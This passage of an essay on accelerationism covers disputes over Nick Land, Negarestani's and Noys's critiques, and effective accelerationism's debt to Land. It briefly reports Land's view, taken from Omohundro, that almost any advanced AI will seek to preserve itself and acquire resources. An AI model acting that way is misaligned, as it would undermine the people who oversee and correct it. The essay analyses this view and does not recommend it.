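Others thought this kind of attention gave Land respectability. In February 2017, protesters campaigned to close LD50, a London art gallery that had included him in a series of talks on neoreaction the year before. The gallery defended the talks as a free exploration of ideas. In March, the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where Land taught, ended its relationship with him over his posts about Muslims and immigrants. Bauer and Tomažin mention that the organisers of a conference on Land's legacy, planned for the same year, promised in advance not to promote neoreaction.

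These disputes concerned two separate questions: whether to study Land's work and whether to give him a post or platform. Critics can study "The Dark Enlightenment" even if a school dismisses its author. In an essay for Verso Books, Wark read the early Land "for the symptoms of the age" and left his later politics aside. Kronic's argument justifies analysing Land's politics, but it doesn't show that he needed another platform to present them.

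### If people cannot steer, who accelerates?

Brassier had asked in 2010 who could choose to accelerate if choice is an illusion. Kronic made a milder version of this point in 2014, writing that "the very act of theorising" suggests there is something to be done. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Lithuanian journal, argues that Land follows real tendencies in capitalism but contradicts himself when he celebrates capital's independence from people.

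Land could avoid the problem by describing the process without recommending anything. He came close to this in 2017, when he called accelerationism "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". But he also promoted neoreaction, said it had a programme and argued about tactics, so he was still asking people to choose. Brassier later defended what he called Prometheanism, the view that no feature of the human condition is beyond deliberate change. Williams told Salemy that he had learned from Brassier that people must understand the world to transform it.

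In *Malign Velocities* (2014), Noys criticized left and right accelerationists together, arguing that they mistake a fantasy of speed for an escape from capitalism. He saw the CCRU as blaming the left for failing to "go all the way to capitalism" and treating socialists' caution as the obstacle to liberation. He discussed Srnicek and Williams only in the conclusion, along with the playwright Bertolt Brecht's idea of refunctioning, or putting existing means to new uses. According to the media theorist Alexander Galloway, Noys would drop accelerationism's love of capitalism but keep its extremism. Noys's criticism is effective against Land's delight in dissolution, but less so against the manifesto's plans for shorter working hours and public planning, which contain little that is thrilling.

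The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani challenged Land's idea of the inhuman. In "The Labor of the Inhuman", printed in the Reader in 2014, he argued that being human means accepting commitments and revising them when their consequences prove them wrong, which can eventually change what people think a human being is. For Negarestani, the inhuman is therefore a capacity that people already have, whereas in Land's work it is an outside force that overwhelms them.

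Negarestani returned to the argument in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, an openly polemical talk from December 2025. His main objection is that "selection is not justification". Markets and wars determine what survives, but survival does not make the survivor right or even good at anything in particular, since a factory may stay in business because its rival burned down. Similarly, a price reflects the outcome of a bargain, including any coercion behind it, and gives no reason to think the outcome is fair.

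Negarestani also argues against Land's claim that if people have to go through a superintelligent oracle, which Land named Pythia, to get anything they want, then they really want Pythia. He replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing.

Land gave a reply of sorts in the interview with Bauer and Tomažin. He said science works because experiments eliminate bad theories regardless of what any committee would prefer, and he wanted the same discipline everywhere. Negarestani values that discipline too, but says it depends on shared standards for what counts as a mistake. An experiment can refute a theory only if researchers can say what the theory predicted and check the result. A bankruptcy or a lost war does not test a theory in this way. Negarestani's talk also discusses Vincent Le, a defender of Land who expects superior intelligences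 to filter out human errors better than argument can. That might happen, but people would still need some standard for judging those intelligences superior.

Negarestani's objection refutes Land's assumption that whatever wins is an improvement, but not the prediction that self-improving machines will outcompete everything else. That prediction could come true no matter how bad the result is.

### After the split

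Srnicek had given up on the label by October 2017. He told Gureev (2018), in *Beyond Endless Winter*, that "accelerationism" had become useless, "liable to mean anything to anyone". He also doubted that left and right versions made sense as a pair, because he saw no shared project. He described the manifesto as "a very Marxist project" about using capitalism's achievements to move beyond it. He and Williams had already moved on to universal basic income and the end of wage labour. In his 2017 introduction, Land described this change as left accelerationism's collapse back into traditional socialism.

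Srnicek still had an empirical argument against Land. He told Gureev that growth, productivity and wages had all been slowing since the 1970s, so capitalism was unlikely to drive endless acceleration. But he also thought that machine learning was yielding dwindling results and that another "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, was quite possible. AI then advanced far faster than he expected, though his worry that a few companies would control it has proved more accurate.

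Land now placed his hopes in a younger group online, the unconditional accelerationists (U/Acc). They rejected both the left's plan to redirect the process and the right's plan to remove obstacles to it, because they believed no political programme could control it. This position avoids the contradiction of urging people to steer something nobody can steer, but it leaves them little to do except watch. The *U/Acc Primer* says that the position's ideas are not very different from accelerationism's core observations.

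The primer still recommends Urbanomic's Reader as the best starting point for newcomers. A similar note at the end of Land's 2017 essay calls the book "by far the most comprehensive introduction to accelerationism", with the caveat that much had happened since 2014.

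## Effective accelerationism and its debt to Land, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced a new movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc). In his launch tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several readers asked what he was talking about, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.

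The founders told their story in a live audio discussion on Twitter. According to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript, Verdon and another anonymous user, bayeslord, got to know each other in late-night conversations with an audience of about five to twenty. Both disliked the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and its warnings about AI. A third user, whom Verdon remembered as Zesty, coined the name e/acc to make fun of EA. Verdon said he wanted to cheer up talented friends who had come to believe that AI would kill everyone. Bayeslord said they kept their principles short because they were busy, and found that this gave critics less to attack.

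### The argument from physics

In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the fullest founding statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. England proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and release that energy well. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns more of it into entropy, or disorder.

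The exponential comes from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, under which a process that produces an amount of entropy σ, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is e^σ times as likely as the same process running backwards. That is about 148 times for σ = 5 and about 22,000 times for σ = 10. The theorem helps explain why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves, but it doesn't rank possible futures. Ranking them would also require knowing how easily matter can reach each one, and most planets may have no route to a civilisation.

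Verdon and bayeslord extend the principle to society. They argue that evolution favours organisms that replicate, that replication uses energy, and that intelligence helps organisms find resources faster than evolution alone could. They treat companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and say that markets send resources to those that are useful to civilisation. They conclude that capitalism is "a form of intelligence". In a footnote, they add that Land emphasised the same idea in his "original founding text for accelerationism".

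Their case against regulation relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry grows by 10% a year and the other half shrinks by 10%. Average growth is zero in the first year, but the growing firms then make up 55% of the industry, so average growth in the second year is 1%. If the rates are 30% instead of 10%, second-year growth is 9%. They argue that regulation makes firms more alike and so slows this improvement. They also argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic economy, so governments should let markets determine what AI is good for.

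But under Fisher's theorem, anything that grows counts as fit, including a company that grows by selling something addictive. Variety is also worth the risk only if failures stay small. When a firm goes bankrupt, its rivals carry on, whereas the people most worried about AI fear an accident that nobody would survive. In the Twitter discussion, Verdon granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" but said it brings more upside too. That answer works for product launches but does not address an irrecoverable loss.

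Verdon and bayeslord say e/acc follows the "will of the universe" and has no particular allegiance to biological life. They expect that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars.

A reader's comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger organisms. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but that is no reason to let her die, because a physical tendency does not show what anyone ought to want.

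A critic in the EA forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, because you will lose. That answer addresses whether people can avoid the outcome, not whether the outcome is good. It is also hard to reconcile with the campaign against regulation. If governments can slow AI down, as Verdon fears, people have a choice and need a reason to choose speed.

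Verdon could give a better answer. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he holds that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This ethical premise is reasonable, but it makes the thermodynamics secondary. He would then have to show that unregulated competition produces conscious machines. He and bayeslord assert that unconscious superintelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but offer no evidence.

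### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the Twitter discussion in early 2023. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and offered to "channel my inner Nick Land", but said he was no expert and had not yet read Deleuze. In his summary, science, technology and finance came together a few centuries ago and began to produce intelligence outside any single person's head. He described companies as crude AIs and said engineers were now building real ones.

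This is a fair sketch of Land's theory. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, added that the machine might not work for humanity's benefit, and Andreessen agreed that Land would describe mankind as enslaved to it. The two then discarded that part of the theory. Masad said that e/acc sees capitalism as a thing that "keeps giving", and Andreessen answered, "It's actually good." Masad said this was what "effective" meant in the movement's name.

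That October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) credited Land with the term "techno-capital machine". Andreessen argues that competition lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money for other things, and that their new demand pays for more invention. He says the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

To show who benefits from technology, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. An invention worth $100 million to society would then earn its maker $2 million and leave $98 million for everyone else. The estimate is a good reply to the claim that only owners gain from technology, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how people share the $98 million or how much harm a disastrous invention might do. Andreessen also calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone slowed down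 AI that could have saved them, but he leaves out any deaths that developing AI too quickly might cause.

| | Land | Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Profits and machines multiply each other until the system changes beyond recognition | Competition selects the organisations that capture most energy | Cheaper goods, new demand and better technology reinforce one another |
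| Regulation | A belated attempt to regain control | Suppresses the variety that adaptation needs | Replaces local knowledge with central planning and costs lives |
| Human welfare | Gives humanity no special claim | Values intelligence in any body | Promises abundance for everyone |
| Source of the argument | Kant, French philosophy and cybernetics | Thermodynamics and evolutionary biology | Free-market economics |

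Verdon is closer to Land than Andreessen is, because he accepts that machines may succeed human beings. Andreessen's view is probably more common. A commenter on *What is up with e/acc* thinks most supporters simply like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better.

### How Land reached Silicon Valley

The citations of Land by name are the best evidence that e/acc owes something to him, but they do not identify a book. Verdon and bayeslord leave Land's "founding text" untitled, though they look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of "Meltdown". The phrase is too unusual to be a coincidence, but they could have read "Meltdown" free online rather than in a book, or seen the phrase in other people's tweets. Andreessen may have picked up "techno-capital machine" from Verdon, who used it repeatedly in their conversation seven months before the manifesto.

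The founders said less about their own reading. Verdon traced e/acc to physics, a period of nihilism and engineers' frustration with bureaucracy at big technology companies. Andreessen could summarise Land's theory but named no work by him. A later interview with Verdon, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, has a chapter called "Hyperstition vs AI Doom", so the CCRU's word had entered the debate around him too. The other chapters cover his physics framework, the proposal to pause AI and the danger of "doomers" centralising power, which were his themes from the start.

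Similar ideas are much weaker evidence of a debt to Land, because they could have come from elsewhere. Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence" just before he invokes Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices gather knowledge no planner has. Silicon Valley also had its own advocates of decentralisation. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* observes that Land's 1994 remarks to the BBC about flat, bottom-up networks could have come from any issue of *Wired* from that period. The 56 "patron saints" listed at the end of Andreessen's manifesto include *Wired*'s Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto as well as Land, Verdon and bayeslord.

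Andreessen may not have read Urbanomic's Reader, and his manifesto shows little sign of its influence. Land is the only contributor to the Reader on his list, which leaves out Marx, Deleuze, Plant and Fisher. The list does include the Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whose own manifesto Andreessen paraphrases. His ancestry for accelerationism is therefore closer to the one Noys drew up as an accusation, which starts with the Futurists, than to the one Kronic and Avanessian assembled in the Reader.

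*Fanged Noumena* has a better claim to influence. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* says that "Every self-respecting tech bro owns a well-thumbed copy". This is a columnist's joke, unsupported by sales figures or named readers, but it suggests that owning the book had become a sign of belonging in tech circles. Neither Verdon and bayeslord's notes nor Andreessen's manifesto mentions it.

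Twitter is the best-documented route, since Verdon named it as the movement's birthplace. Land's blog Xenosystems was also available while e/acc was forming. The blog disappeared from the internet in 2022, according to Wikipedia's entry on Land. Passage Press's collection of the posts came out in 2024, too late to influence either text. Another possible source is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about how competition destroys the things people value. Alexander discussed Land for readers in the rationalist community, which e/acc later mocked, but he used Land's vision as a warning. Urbanomic may have had an indirect influence, because people who summarised Land online could have read him in *Fanged Noumena*. Some of them probably did, but nobody in the founders' circle has been shown to have learned of him that way.

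### Land on his new audience

Press attention to Land grew sharply in the autumn of 2025. In October the podcaster Conrad Flynn told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that people in the industry were using AI to conjure demons. Carlson puzzled over a picture of the CCRU's Numogram. The same month a16z released a discussion of Land, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), which describes him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

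*The New Yorker*'s profile of Land followed in 2026. That May, *The Paris End* reported on the launch of Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands*, the first book-length appraisal of Land. Lê had written most of it in 2017 and 2018. The profiles and podcasts came two years or more after Andreessen's manifesto and were partly a result of his endorsement. They are evidence of Land's fame, but not of e/acc's origins.

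Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much he had influenced the technology industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He thought the question was backwards, because in his theory the ideas come from the future and reached him first. No evidence about books or blogs could count against this theory. He was more convincing when he pointed out that engineers train large language models instead of programming them, as his bet on neural networks in "Meltdown" had anticipated. He called today's AI an "eschatological moment of triumphant liberal technology".

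Land did not discuss e/acc by name in either of his two magazine interviews that autumn, but some of his remarks contradict it. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* quotes him as saying, "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." Verdon also connects acceleration with entropy, but he expects it to lead to a greater civilisation, while Land was talking about institutions falling apart.

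Land and Andreessen also disagree about how AI will behave. On a podcast that The New World quotes, Land adopted the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers who want to slow AI down rely on the same argument, but Land disagrees with them about whether anyone can or should prevent this outcome. Andreessen, by contrast, writes that all the machines "work for us".

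Land also declines to say the process is good. When Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, said that asking whether Land was "for this" missed the point, Land replied, "Totally." E/acc cannot take that position because it asks engineers to work towards the outcome and governments to stay out of the way. Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026) separates Land from the "tech bros" on similar grounds, since they treat accelerationism as a weapon while he saw something darker.

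Andreessen has remained interested in the movement's theory. In August 2025 a16z posted his appearance on the philosophy podcast Hermitix, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, in which he discussed e/acc's "thermodynamic roots", according to the summary (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025).

### Critics and former insiders

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, his preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2025) takes e/acc as proof that the right-wing branch of accelerationism has outlasted the left. He says that e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction. William Gibson imagined corporations in his novels as living, possibly conscious things and meant it as a nightmare, which Noys argues e/acc turns into a promise. He sees "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism" both in e/acc and among far-right terrorists who use "accelerationism" to mean provoking racial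 conflict.

E/acc fits right accelerationism in wanting to stop politics from obstructing capital, but its members don't necessarily share Land's hostility to democracy. Andreessen's manifesto says that technological strength protects liberal democracies, and the investor Garry Tan, another supporter, calls himself a "moderate Democrat". E/acc has even less in common with the terrorists, since it wants economic growth and its co-founder bayeslord explicitly disavowed violence.

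Tan's politics were part of what annoyed Mattie Colquhoun, who writes the Xenogothic blog and still identifies as an accelerationist. Colquhoun's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". For Colquhoun, accelerationism was a revolutionary idea. Its left-wing bloggers took Land's description of capitalism seriously to prove his conclusions wrong, and Fisher wanted to accelerate only the desires that capitalism creates and cannot satisfy. E/acc does not try to distinguish its idea of progress from capitalist development.

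If Colquhoun is right, e/acc took little from Land beyond some striking vocabulary. This is a good description of Andreessen's manifesto, most of which does not depend on Land. It is less true of Verdon, who looks forward to moving consciousness out of human bodies, a hope that ordinary market optimists do not share.

Adina Glickstein was more interested in why Land had become fashionable. In Spike's *Nick Land November*, she calls the fascination with him "a kind of veil" over familiar kinds of exploitation. She points to weak protection for workers, and to AI companies that invest in one another without a clear path to profit. She agrees with Land that capital is a vast force beyond any individual's control, but she thinks people built the present situation through policy and regulation, and that firms invoke inevitability as cover for restructuring industries in their own interest. Her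 argument doesn't show that AI is avoidable, since a convenient belief can still be true, but it does give a reason to ask for evidence when investors in AI say that nobody can stop it.

The journalist Gil Durán, who wrote *The Nerd Reich* (2026), concentrates on political projects. Long Lead describes his reporting on the "network state", a plan supported by Thiel and Andreessen to run a technology-heavy country like a corporation. The idea resembles the company-states that Land took from Yarvin. Verdon and bayeslord also praise it in a footnote, where they hope for an "archipelago of network states" that compete for members. But they credit the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, so this part of e/acc's politics may owe nothing directly to Land.

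Kronic has taken accelerationism in a different direction with *Cute Accelerationism*, written with the theorist Amy Ireland and published by Urbanomic in 2024. The book treats cuteness as a process that changes people before they have decided to let it, much as falling in love does. Iadarola interviewed them both for Spike in January 2025 (*Is Accelerationism the Same Thing As Falling in Love?*). Kronic described the classic model as a "somewhat macho, martial vision of an ominous future", in which people must become hard and cold to side with the machines. Kronic preferred the example of kittens, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, gave when asked what he had never expected the internet to produce.

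Iadarola lists effective accelerationism among accelerationism's factions, but Kronic says nothing directly about it in the interview. Kronic rejects the "stupid ideas" that accelerationism means making things worse, destroying humanity or "bringing forth the great singularity". Kronic also returns to Deleuze and Guattari's point that capitalism releases new possibilities and then locks them down again, a point that Land dropped and Andreessen never took up. Ireland says accelerationism is not about "us humans imposing our will on history", whereas Andreessen's manifesto defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".
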